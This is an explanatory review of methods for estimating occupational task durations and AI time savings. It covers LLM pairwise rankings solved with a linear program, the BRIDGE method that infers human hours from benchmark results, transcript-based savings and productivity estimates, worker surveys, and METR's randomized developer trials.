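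Researchers could test the weekly hours fairly easily in a few occupations. Time-and-motion studies have already measured how physicians and nurses divide their days, and a model's answers for the same activities should come close to those results. Until someone makes that comparison, the main warning sign is the weekly total, which the prompt tells Claude to ignore. Direct estimates of this kind tend to add up to more hours than a working week contains.

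## Inferring durations from rankings and from AI success rates

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked a language model how long one instance of each task takes. They multiplied the answers by O*NET frequencies, and the totals exceeded the hours that people report working in the Current Population Survey. Compression alone could cause this, because short tasks tend to be more frequent. If a model estimates 42 minutes for a 12-minute task that a worker does seven times a day, the task appears to take 4.9 hours a day instead of 1.4.

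They therefore had the model judge only which of two tasks takes longer. A linear program then found durations consistent with those judgments, the frequencies and the length of a working day. BRIDGE, a method by Liu and colleagues, instead uses data on which AI systems can do a task to infer how long it takes people.

### Ranking tasks in pairs

GPT-5.2 compared every pair of tasks within each occupation. An occupation with 20 tasks, which is about the average, has 190 pairs. For each pair, the model could answer that the first task takes longer, that the second does, that they take about the same time, or that it couldn't decide. The prompt's instructions were to ignore how often workers do the tasks, to leave out waiting unless the worker has to stay engaged, and to assume a typical worker without generative AI. Its examples include a barber's haircut, which takes longer than a phone call,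 and a pair that can't be decided, taking a payment and answering a booking call.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept a judgment only if GPT-5.2 assigned a probability of at least 70% to one task being longer. They then ranked the tasks with Copeland's method, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats head to head. The rule produces a ranking even when some judgments are missing or form a loop, with A longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. The comparisons for 876 occupations cost $250, so researchers can cheaply repeat them when jobs change.

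This ranking replaces Bouquet and Sheffi's assumption of equal durations, but it doesn't show how much longer one task takes than another. Two neighboring tasks could take 10 and 11 minutes, or 10 minutes and a whole day. Tasks that GPT-5.2 rated as equally long also get different ranks, and the linear program then forces their estimated durations to differ.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared four thresholds between 60% and 90% and chose 70% because it gave the highest rank correlation with Anthropic's published time estimates and constrained the linear program the most. Since they used both results to choose the threshold, neither is a fully independent check on the method.

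### One day of a long project

The prompt defines an instance as one completion of the task, except when the work takes several sessions. For writing a book, an instance is the time a typical worker spends making meaningful progress in one day. A 600-hour book therefore counts as a few hours of writing, much like an essay finished in one day.

This can work for time shares if the frequency also counts days of writing. But O*NET's respondents never saw this definition. If a manager spends five days a year on an annual report and gives its frequency as "yearly or less", counting one day per instance and one instance per year would capture only a fifth of the time spent on the report.

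The exception is a bigger problem for forecasts based on time horizons. Under this definition, no instance should last longer than a day, so the data can't show how many tasks are long projects.

### The linear program

The program looks for an instance duration w for each task in an occupation, given the task's daily frequency f:

maximize w(longest task) − w(shortest task)

subject to

- the sum of w × f over all tasks = 7 hours
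- w for each task ≥ w for the next task down the ranking + ε
- every w ≥ 0

The first constraint is the identity for time shares, assuming a seven-hour working day and no two tasks done at once. The second requires the durations to follow the ranking, with neighboring tasks at least ε apart. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maximize the difference in duration between the longest and shortest tasks because they expect it to be large in most occupations.

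Consider a job with only three tasks. The worker answers an inquiry seven times a day, prepares a case file once a day and writes a report once a week, or 0.2 times a day. GPT-5.2 ranks the report as longest and the inquiry as shortest. Without any required gap or objective, the evidence allows these ranges:

| Task | Instances per day | Shortest possible duration | Longest possible duration |
|---|---|---|---|
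| Answering an inquiry | 7 | 0 | 51 minutes |
| Preparing a case file | 1 | 0 | 5.8 hours |
| Writing the report | 0.2 | 51 minutes | 35 hours |

The limit on inquiries is useful. Seven one-hour inquiries would fill the day and leave no time for the longer tasks, so an inquiry can take at most 51 minutes. The report, however, could take anywhere from under an hour to a full working week.

The objective picks one solution from these ranges. An extra minute per inquiry uses up seven minutes of the day, while an extra minute on the report uses only 12 seconds. To make the difference as large as possible, the program gives inquiries no time, gives the case file exactly ε, and puts everything else into the report:

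| Required gap ε | Inquiry | Case file | Report | Report's time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | Close to 0 | 35 hours | Almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 1 hour | 30 hours | 86% |
| 5 hours | 0 | 5 hours | 10 hours | 29% |

Five hours is the largest gap that fits into the day. The report's share of working time falls from nearly all of it to less than a third across the rows, even though the evidence about the job is the same in each row.

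The same pattern holds for any number of tasks, as long as the whole ranking is enforced. The shortest task gets no time, each task after it except the longest gets ε more than the one before, and the longest gets whatever time remains. Every duration except the longest is therefore ε multiplied by the number of tasks ranked below it. The ranking comes from GPT-5.2's judgments, and the researchers choose ε.

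Durations of 10 or 35 hours also contradict the prompt, which limits an instance to a day's work. If the program capped every instance at seven hours, the solution with a tiny ε would be 0, 5.6 and 7 hours. The case file would then take up most of the worker's time, rather than the report.

### How much depends on ε

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe ε but give no value for it, referring only to "nontrivial values". The value they used was too large for any solution to satisfy the full ranking in 64% of occupations. In those cases, they removed the ranking constraints on the lowest-ranked task and tried again, working upward until a solution existed.

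A simple case shows why this happened so often. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks and a worker does each once a day. If the shortest task takes no time and each later one takes ε longer than the one before, the longest takes 19ε and all 20 together take 190ε. For the tasks to fit into seven hours, ε can be at most 2.2 minutes, so the longest task can take at most 42 minutes.

With a gap of five minutes, the procedure would have to drop the constraints on the seven lowest tasks. The program would assign zero minutes to eight tasks, between 5 and 55 minutes to the next eleven, and 90 minutes to the longest. With a gap of two minutes, it would assign zero minutes to only one task, and the second-longest would get 36 minutes instead of 55.

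Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried an objective that maximizes the smallest amount of daily time given to any task. In the three-task job with a tiny ε, this objective would split the day evenly among the tasks, so that an inquiry takes 20 minutes, a case file 2.3 hours and the report 11.7 hours. The report's share of time would fall from nearly 100% to 33%.

On the real data, though, the alternative objective made little difference to their conclusions about exposure to AI. They explain that few solutions remain once the procedure has removed just enough constraints. The 20-task job with a five-minute gap behaves this way. Under the alternative objective, the eight lowest tasks would get 1.5 minutes each instead of none, and the longest would take 61.5 minutes instead of 90. The results therefore depend less on the objective, but only because ε already determines most of them.

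For each occupation, they measured how much other solutions could differ from the one they had reported. They looked for the furthest solutions by maximizing and minimizing every task's duration and by searching in 1,000 random directions and their opposites. They calculated distance as the square root of the sum of squared differences in daily hours. The largest distance they found averaged 1.5 hours across occupations, with a maximum of 6.05 hours.

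A distance of 1.5 hours means moving at least 1.06 hours of the seven-hour day from some tasks to others. If the differences were spread evenly over 20 tasks, it would mean moving 3.4 hours, nearly half the day. The distance also depends on ε. In the three-task job, it is about nine hours when ε is close to zero and zero when ε is five hours. A short distance therefore shows that few solutions were available, but not that the program's solution is accurate.

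### Comparing the ranking with workers' rankings

To test the order of the tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited 86 full-time workers from five occupations through Prolific. The participants learned what counts as a single instance of a task, said which task in each pair takes a typical worker longer, and could then correct the ranking that their answers implied. The final sample was 52 people, after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check, contradicted themselves on more than two of five repeated pairs, or got more than one of eight easy practice questions wrong.

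The researchers combined the rankings within each occupation and compared the result with the program's order, using Kendall's tau:

| Occupation | Workers kept (recruited) | Program and combined ranking | Average worker and combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 10 (15) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Lawyers | 10 (16) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 10 (23) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
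| Software developers | 11 (14) | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 11 (18) | 0.50 | 0.46 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means two rankings agree on 75% of pairs, and 0.66 means 83%. The correlation was statistically significant in every occupation except customer service, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold.

The program agreed with the combined ranking about as well as a typical worker did. This is a good result, especially because the combined ranking includes each worker's own answers, which gives workers an advantage. The evidence is still thin. The reported significance levels suggest that the comparisons covered only about ten tasks per occupation, and all five occupations involve mostly office work. More than half of the secretaries failed the checks, so those who remained may have been unusually careful.

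The test also can't show whether the hours are right. Durations of 0, 5 and 10 hours would get the same tau as durations of 0, 1 and 30 hours, because their order is the same. The researchers didn't test the frequencies this way, and only checked that the most and least frequent tasks in a few occupations looked sensible. For example, they calculated that oral surgeons administer anesthesia 4.63 times a day and perform laser surgery for snoring 0.084 times a day, or about once every 12 working days.

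Measuring a few durations would help more than improving the objective. If an observer found that an inquiry takes 15 minutes and a case file two hours, those tasks would fill 3.75 hours of the day. The remaining 3.25 hours would go to the report, for a total of 16.25 hours a week. Small timing errors could still produce a large error in the report's estimate, since timing each inquiry five minutes too short would add almost three hours to it. But the estimate would be based on evidence about the job, and the researcher wouldn't need to choose ε.

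Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the method to estimate time shares, which change the list of occupations most exposed to AI, not to supply durations for forecasts. The ranking is its best-supported part. A forecaster who took the hours at face value would be relying partly on the gap the researchers chose.

### How BRIDGE turns AI results into hours

BRIDGE starts from records of which AI systems succeeded at which tasks. It uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that testing organizations developed to compare students who answered different questions. For each combination of an AI system and a task,

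probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of succeeding. When a is zero, strong and weak systems do equally well, so the task can't be used to measure ability.

Liu and colleagues estimated all these quantities together from five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI. The data included results for 51% of the possible pairs of system and task. Missing results matter less here than they would for a simple success rate, because item response theory takes into account the ability of the systems that attempted each task. If only recent systems have attempted a task, its success rate makes it look easy. When Liu and colleagues estimated times from success rates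 alone, the estimates were far too short.

The difficulty scale has no natural unit. To convert it into time, Liu and colleagues used 170 METR tasks with known human times h and fitted a straight line:

log h = slope × b + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a tenfold increase in duration corresponds to about 2.8 units. Difficulty explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time. For tasks like METR's, the line should therefore produce estimates about 90% as spread out as the actual durations, which is much less compression than Claude showed on software tickets.

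*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a reason to expect a logistic link between duration and success. In the Bradley–Terry model, two competitors' chances of winning are proportional to their strengths. If an AI system's strength is its time horizon and a task's strength is its duration, the system has a one in three chance of succeeding at a task twice as long as its horizon. The argument also allows for an extra parameter when the durations contain errors.

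### Checks against recorded times

The converted times were tested on the other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's median estimates rose at each step across the four duration groups. They matched the groups much better than estimates from Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 did.

On Cybench's security problems, 92.3% of the estimates fell between half and double the recorded time. But R² was only 0.45, so most of the recorded times were probably close to one another. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, guessing the same typical time for every problem would have put at least 80% of the guesses within a factor of two of the recorded time. Cybench records only the fastest team's time, so a method calibrated on METR's times should have given somewhat longer times than Cybench's.

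Liu and colleagues left out Cybench problems that no AI system had solved, because universal failure shows only that a task is beyond every system's ability. A task that needs ten times the ability of the best system looks the same as one that needs a hundred times. This is a serious limitation for forecasting, since forecasters want to predict when AI will be able to do the tasks it can't do yet.

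In a summary for ICML, a machine learning conference, Liu and colleagues say the method also gives accurate times for machine learning tasks. Their evidence is indirect, because they had no human times to compare with for the benchmark, MLE-bench, which consists of old data science competitions. They split each competition into three tasks: making a valid entry, beating the median competitor and winning a medal. BRIDGE gave longer times for the more demanding goals, mostly between 4 and 64 hours for medals. That order makes sense, and it shows how much a duration depends on the quality required, which O*NET's task statements don't specify.

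Removing half of the results had little effect on BRIDGE's difficulty estimates, which still had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original estimates. BRIDGE can therefore measure difficulty for AI with incomplete data, but converting that difficulty into human time needs separate evidence.

### When difficulty is not duration

The weakest results are for ordinary office work. GDPval contains tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks often involve reading reference files and producing finished documents. BRIDGE's estimates for them are most often between 4 and 15 minutes, which seems too short for much of this work.

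One possible reason is that the grading was too generous. Gemini 3 Pro graded the GDPval answers without seeing an expert's answer, and Liu and colleagues counted four points out of five as success. Generous grading makes tasks look easier, and BRIDGE estimates shorter times for easier tasks. AI systems may also be better at writing documents than at software tasks that take people equally long. BRIDGE would then underestimate how long the documents take people, even with perfect grading.

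In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's own data, tasks of about the same difficulty could take a human anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes, but BRIDGE's straight line gives a single figure. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line would stay straight beyond that.

They also found that AI results depend heavily on features of a task other than its length. If success depended only on the system and the task's duration, as METR's basic curve assumes, all of a system's runs on a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. A system that fails once at a task will probably keep failing at it, even if it usually succeeds at others of the same length. BRIDGE's difficulty score includes the effects of all these features, which the conversion then counts as extra or missing hours.

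The calibration times contain errors too. In METR's later set of 228 tasks, 29% of the human times are experts' estimates because METR had no valid measurements, often because too few people had succeeded at the task.

For most occupational tasks, the link between AI success and task duration may be too weak to infer duration from success rates. On the flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found, a tenfold increase in task length lowers a 50% success rate by only about seven percentage points. A seven-point error in the measured success rate would therefore make the inferred duration wrong by a factor of ten. On METR's much steeper curve for a typical AI system, the same error would change the inferred duration by about a third.

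### Circular forecasts

Suppose lawyers need eight hours for a certain kind of contract, but AI systems with a 30-minute horizon on METR's tasks succeed at it half the time. BRIDGE would estimate that the contract takes 30 minutes. A forecaster who compared this estimate with METR's horizons would get the right date for AI reaching a 50% success rate on the contract, but only because the estimate was derived from AI success rates. An economist who used it to calculate how much legal work AI could save would underestimate the savings by a factor of 16.

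BRIDGE's estimated times also can't show that AI does worse on longer tasks. In Liu and colleagues' plots, success rates fall as the estimated times rise, but they have to, because the times are difficulty scores converted into units of time. Testing the relationship requires human times from another source.

The choice of a straight line is also somewhat circular. Liu and colleagues justify it by combining two trends. If AI capability grows exponentially, ability on their scale rises steadily over time. METR's horizons grow exponentially, so the logarithm of the horizon also rises steadily. Ability should therefore be proportional to the logarithm of human time. The good fit on METR's tasks is independent support for this, but only for those tasks.

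Liu and colleagues then use the line to estimate that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, and describe this as independently reproducing METR's result. Part of the evidence is new, because the AI systems released from mid-2025 onward had no METR results in the data. Their abilities were estimated from other benchmarks, where progress continued at a similar pace. But the conversion from ability to hours still comes from METR. A doubling every six months means the best systems gained about 1.7 units of ability a year. If one unit corresponded to 1.5 times as much human time instead of 2.26, the same progress would double the horizon only once a year.

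Forecasting when AI will succeed at a task doesn't require converting the task's difficulty into human time. Suppose the difficulty is two units above the ability of today's best system. With ability rising 1.7 units a year, AI would reach a 50% success rate in about 14 months. Converting to hours first makes the task 5.1 times as long as the current horizon, or 2.35 doublings. At six months per doubling, that also takes about 14 months. The human time cancels out, so a mistake in the conversion wouldn't change the forecast.

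## Estimates of time saved with AI

Errors in task durations can also cancel when researchers estimate how much time AI saves, because time saved depends on a ratio:

time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

Suppose a report takes a worker two hours without AI and 30 minutes with it. The table shows how different errors change the result:

| Estimate | Time without AI | Time with AI | Time saved | Hours saved |
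|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both times correct | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 75% | 1.5 |
| Both times doubled | 4 hours | 1 hour | 75% | 3 |
| Only the time without AI doubled | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 88% | 3.5 |
| Half of the time with AI left out | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 88% | 1.75 |

Doubling both times leaves the percentage correct, although it doubles the hours saved. An error in only one of them changes the percentage too.

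Compression doesn't cancel out of the estimated saving, even if it affects the times with and without AI equally. If a model compressed both times as strongly as Claude compressed the durations of software tickets, it would estimate a true saving of 80% as about 52%.

### Labels for tasks that AI could halve

The best-known estimates give each task a category rather than a percentage of time saved. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 sort O*NET tasks into three groups. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot could cut the time it takes by at least half at the same quality. It is exposed through software if a chatbot alone couldn't do this but a program built on the same model could. All other tasks are unexposed, including any that AI would shorten by 40%.

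Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because annotators could interpret it easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. About 15% of tasks were directly exposed. Including tasks that would need additional software raised the share to between 47% and 56%, so most of the exposed tasks depended on programs that annotators had to imagine.

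Human annotators and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure for 81% of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because each labeled only about 15% of tasks as exposed. The correlation between their labels was only 0.22. When exposure through software also counted, agreement was 82%, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. The human annotators had experience reviewing AI answers but mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to.

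A label also doesn't show how much time AI would save, since savings of 50% and 95% get the same label. Mouchel and colleagues kept the halving threshold but rewrote the instructions to cover the agentic chatbots of 2026, which can carry out several steps and use a browser. Differences between their labels and those from 2023 therefore reflect both progress in AI and the change in instructions. Mertens and colleagues, who only needed to screen tasks for their survey, used a threshold of 10%.

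### Simulating a worker step by step

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single label with step-by-step estimates of the time saved. A language model plays a worker in an interview with an economist. It describes the job, divides a task into steps and estimates the minutes each step takes. It then reads an example of a chatbot's answer to a request for help with the task, and estimates how many minutes a chatbot like that would save on each step. The researchers run the simulation three times and take the median time saved.

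In one example, a simulated programmer lists eight steps in designing a program. The chatbot saves 25 of the 60 minutes it takes to draw a workflow diagram, and 10 of the 45 minutes it takes to review the existing code. Altogether, it saves 115 of 290 minutes, or 40%. This total includes some steps that the method later removes because they belong to other tasks. A saving of 40% would fall below Eloundou's threshold, but Wan and colleagues count savings from 25% as moderate exposure.

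In the simulation, 46.6% of occupations have at least half their tasks moderately or highly exposed, compared with 68.7% when a model applies an updated version of Eloundou's rubric. For restaurant hosts taking reservations, the rubric gives a saving of 80 to 100%, while the simulation gives 0 to 25%. According to the simulated host's response, a chatbot can't update the waiting list or call customers unless someone connects it to the restaurant's systems. Part of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about the AI system rather than different estimates of how long the work takes.

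The step-by-step accounts make such assumptions visible, but the times are still a model's guesses. Wan and colleagues compared their results with Claude usage instead of timed work. Of the tasks for which people used Claude, 73% had a predicted time saving of at least 25%. The comparison suggests that the method can identify tasks where AI is useful, but it doesn't test whether the predicted savings are the right size.

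### Reading both times from a transcript

Anthropic estimated that AI saves about 80% of the time on a typical task, using the same 100,000 conversations as its duration estimates. Claude estimated both the hours a professional would need without AI and the minutes the user had spent. For the minutes, Anthropic prompted Claude to consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and time for thinking and reviewing answers. Claude could also include directly relevant work outside the conversation, such as running code.

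Estimated savings for most tasks were between 50% and 95%:

| Task | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% |
| Dealing with hardware problems | 56% |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% |
| Writing invoices and memos | 87% |
| Compiling information from reports | 95% |

Anthropic suggests that the estimated time saving for checking images is low because experts already do it quickly. At the other extreme, Claude estimated that users finished some curriculum development in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%.

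A transcript doesn't show how long a teacher spends correcting a curriculum after closing the chat. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates leave out this work and any later sessions on the same document. In its June 2026 report, the company said it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside user sessions. The omission could be large. For example, an 80% saving would cut an 84-minute task to about 17 minutes, but another half hour of checking would reduce the saving to 44%.

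Anthropic's two checks of Claude's estimates covered only the time without AI. Nobody has checked the estimates of time with AI against the time users actually spent, so there is no evidence that errors in the two estimates cancel out. The sample also consists of tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, probably because they expected it to help.

Appel and colleagues later reported even larger gains, with average speedups of 9 times for prompts that required a high school education and 12 times for those that required a college degree. These correspond to savings of 89% and 92%, whereas a saving of 80% is a speedup of 5 times. Averaging may explain part of the difference. If one task becomes twice as fast and another 20 times as fast, the average speedup is 11 times, which converts to a saving of 91%. But the tasks' individual savings are 50% and 95%, which average 72.5%.

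### From task savings to national productivity

Anthropic used its task estimates to calculate how much AI could raise US labor productivity, the output per hour of work. The method relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics for adding up efficiency gains in different parts of an economy:

productivity gain = sum over tasks of [share of national pay × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)]

A task's share of national wages is its occupation's share multiplied by the task's share of working time in that occupation. Claude also estimated the time shares. Tasks missing from the sample counted as having no gain.

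If every employer adopts the AI of 2025 within ten years, productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. The total gain over the decade is the same as if tasks making up about 11% of national pay became five times as fast and nothing else changed, since a fivefold speedup contributes ln 5, or 1.61, per unit of pay.

The 1.8 figure is very sensitive to errors in the ratio. If Claude's estimates of the time without AI were twice too long for every task, a fivefold speedup would really be 2.5-fold, and the yearly gain would fall to about 1.0 points. Adding half an hour of checking to an 84-minute task, as above, would reduce that task's contribution to the gain by almost two thirds.

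Appel and colleagues revisited the calculation with a million conversations and reported several versions:

| Version | Extra growth per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tasks with at least 200 conversations | 1.8 |
| Tasks with at least 15 conversations | About 5 |
| Gains reduced for failed tasks, Claude.ai | 1.2 |
| Gains reduced for failed tasks, API | 1.0 |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest of the job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
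| Both adjustments, Claude.ai | 0.8 |
| Both adjustments, API | 0.6 |

They describe the first row as replicating the earlier 1.8, but they chose the 200-conversation cutoff because it gave that result. Including rarer tasks, as in the second row, nearly triples the gain, because every task below the cutoff otherwise counts as having no gain.

To account for failures, Appel and colleagues multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate. This is right if workers use Claude only on the parts of a task where it succeeds. The saving is smaller if they try Claude on every task and redo the whole task without AI each time it fails. If Claude succeeds two thirds of the time, using it takes 20% of the original time and the repeats add an average of 33%, which leaves a saving of 47%. If every task worked this way, the yearly gain would be about 0.7 points instead of 1.2.

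The adjustment for slow tasks accounts for how the tasks in a job depend on one another. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach them, so may not become much more productive overall. If workers could instead shift toward the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

The assumption that everyone will adopt AI is also far from current practice. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 5,000 American workers in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. It asked them which of their occupation's ten most important activities they do and which they regularly use AI for. No activity had an adoption rate above 70% among the workers who do it. Exposure scores explained between 7% and 44% of the variation in adoption across activities, depending on the score.

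Bick and colleagues also found a problem with assigning conversations to O*NET activities. Classifiers usually lack information about the user's occupation, so they tend to assign generic labels. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in one dataset were labeled as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. A lawyer revising a brief may be counted as an editor. In a calculation like Anthropic's, such errors assign time savings to the wrong occupations and wages.

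### What workers report

Surveys can include the checking that transcripts miss, but they rely on people to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* gives results from a national survey in March 2026. People who had used AI at work in the previous week said how many more hours they would have needed without it:

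| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |
| No time saved | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

If the last group saved eight hours on average, the overall average would be about 2.3 hours, or roughly 6% of a 40-hour week. This could still be consistent with Anthropic's 80%, since someone who uses AI for work that would otherwise take three hours, and saves 80% of that time, saves 2.4 hours. To calculate the percentage saved on AI-assisted tasks, the survey would also need a question about how long people spent on those tasks.

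Scientists report much larger savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half used AI every day, compared with 24% of workplace AI users in the Census survey. The scientists mostly spent the saved time on more research, so their working hours may not have fallen. They also reported a substantial need to verify AI output.

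In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the reported hours saved. If these workers had overstated their savings by a factor of two, the correct national total would be more than a quarter lower.

Even accurate answers from workers can also mislead about productivity, because AI changes which tasks they do. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, a time saving of 67%. METR also asked three differently worded questions about how AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

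METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand might have taken a week, but without AI the researcher wouldn't have bothered. AI therefore makes the task faster without freeing up a week for other work. Chat transcripts also contain tasks like this, so some of Claude's time estimates are for work that the user might never have done alone.

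METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR thinks the most likely reason is that the staff knew about its earlier experiment, in which developers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

### Randomized trials

A randomized trial measures the time tasks take without AI instead of asking someone to imagine it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a virtual coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. They logged their working time and usually recorded their screens.

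The developers forecast that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterward, they still believed it had shortened the tasks by 20%. Outside experts had predicted savings of 38 to 39%.

If one of the developers' tasks would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 minutes with it, a developer who believed that AI had saved 20% of the time would estimate 149 minutes without AI, which is about 50% too high. If the respondents in METR's later survey overestimated the time without AI by the same proportion, their actual median speedup would be about two times instead of three.

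The slowdown doesn't apply to programming in general. These developers knew their projects well, and only 44% of them had used the main AI tool before. The projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. Earlier trials with set tasks found savings. In one cited by Becker and colleagues, AI cut the time to build a simple web server by 56%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimates a saving of about 21%, with a wide margin of error, for 96 Google engineers on a more complex task.

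Other trials measure output instead of time. Becker and colleagues mention increases of 14 to 51% in measures such as lines of code and completed code changes. These percentages are not directly comparable with time saved, since producing 26% more in the same time saves 21% of the time per unit of output. AI can also inflate the counts by producing longer code or splitting one change into several.

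METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can write and test code on their own. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial and participants | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

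METR considers these results an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, so the trial could not measure this 90% saving.

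Participants were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from working without AI. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If an agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, the developer could log the task as ten minutes or an hour.

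### Why trials and transcripts disagree

Task selection alone could produce most of the gap between the second trial and Anthropic's 80%. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI would shorten seven of them by 5% and the other three by 80%. Across all ten, AI would save 5.5 of 20 hours, or 27.5%. A trial would correctly find a saving of 5% if the developer submitted only the first seven tasks, and chatbot transcripts would correctly show 80% if the developer used the chatbot only for the other three.

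The trial data contain some evidence of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks that developers kept out of the trial probably had larger gains, so METR's estimates for late 2025 are likely too low.

Newer AI probably explains much of the change between METR's two trials. For the developers who returned, the shift from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup is larger than chance would usually produce if the two estimates are independent. Holding back the tasks most suited to AI would have made the speedup look smaller. But the developers had also gained experience with AI tools, and the trials can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of better tools.

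The second trial and the transcripts come from about the same period, so newer models can't explain the gap between them. Besides task selection, the main possible explanations are unrecorded checking and errors in Claude's estimates. A useful test would randomly split the tasks people would normally bring to Claude, then time them doing half with AI, including all later corrections, and half without it. Participants would have to agree to do the second half by hand, which many of METR's developers refused to do. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would prevent people from holding back particular tasks but might lead even more of them to decline to take part.

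## How well the sources agree

Published estimates of task time agree moderately well on how tasks rank from shortest to longest, but much less on how many hours each task takes.

### The order of tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the output of their linear program with Anthropic's estimates and with O*NET's ratings:

| Estimate from the linear program | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
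| Time share | Claude's weekly hours for each task | rho = 0.55, R² = 0.24 (16,510 pairs of occupation and task) |
| Instance duration | Claude's hours for the work in transcripts | rho = 0.54 |
| Time share | O*NET importance | Significant in 504 of 876 occupations, where tau averages 0.47 |
| Time share | Importance × frequency, core tasks only | Significant in 575 of 876, where tau averages 0.61 |
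| Time share | O*NET frequency | Significant in 131 of 876, where tau averages −0.32 |
| Time share | Core or supplemental label | Label explains 1.3% of the variance |

A rho of 0.55 means that two sources put roughly 69% of pairs of tasks in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing.

The averages for O*NET's ratings overstate the relationships because they include only occupations with a significant correlation. In an occupation with 20 tasks, tau needs an absolute value above about 0.32 to be significant. The average of 0.47 for importance leaves out 372 occupations where the correlation was weaker or absent.

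Core tasks take 0.38 hours a day on average and supplemental tasks 0.25, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, while Eloundou weights them 2 to 1. But times vary so much among tasks with the same label that the label hardly helps in estimating how long a given task takes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared how evenly the two sets of time shares divide the day. In their regression, an increase in Claude's share from 0 to 1 goes with an extra 5.29 hours a day in theirs. Identical shares would give 7 hours, so they conclude that their shares are closer to uniform than Claude's. Their own figures imply the opposite. A slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the spreads, and an R² of 0.237 means a correlation of 0.49:

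ratio of spreads = 5.29 ÷ (0.49 × 7) = 1.55

The linear program's shares are therefore about 55% more spread out than Claude's, as one would expect from a program that makes the longest task as long as possible.

### Frequency or duration

The result for frequency conflicts with Bouquet and Sheffi, who treat frequency as the main source of information about time shares. If Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are right, frequency alone is almost useless for estimating time shares, or even misleading. Each conclusion depends on an assumption about how long tasks take.

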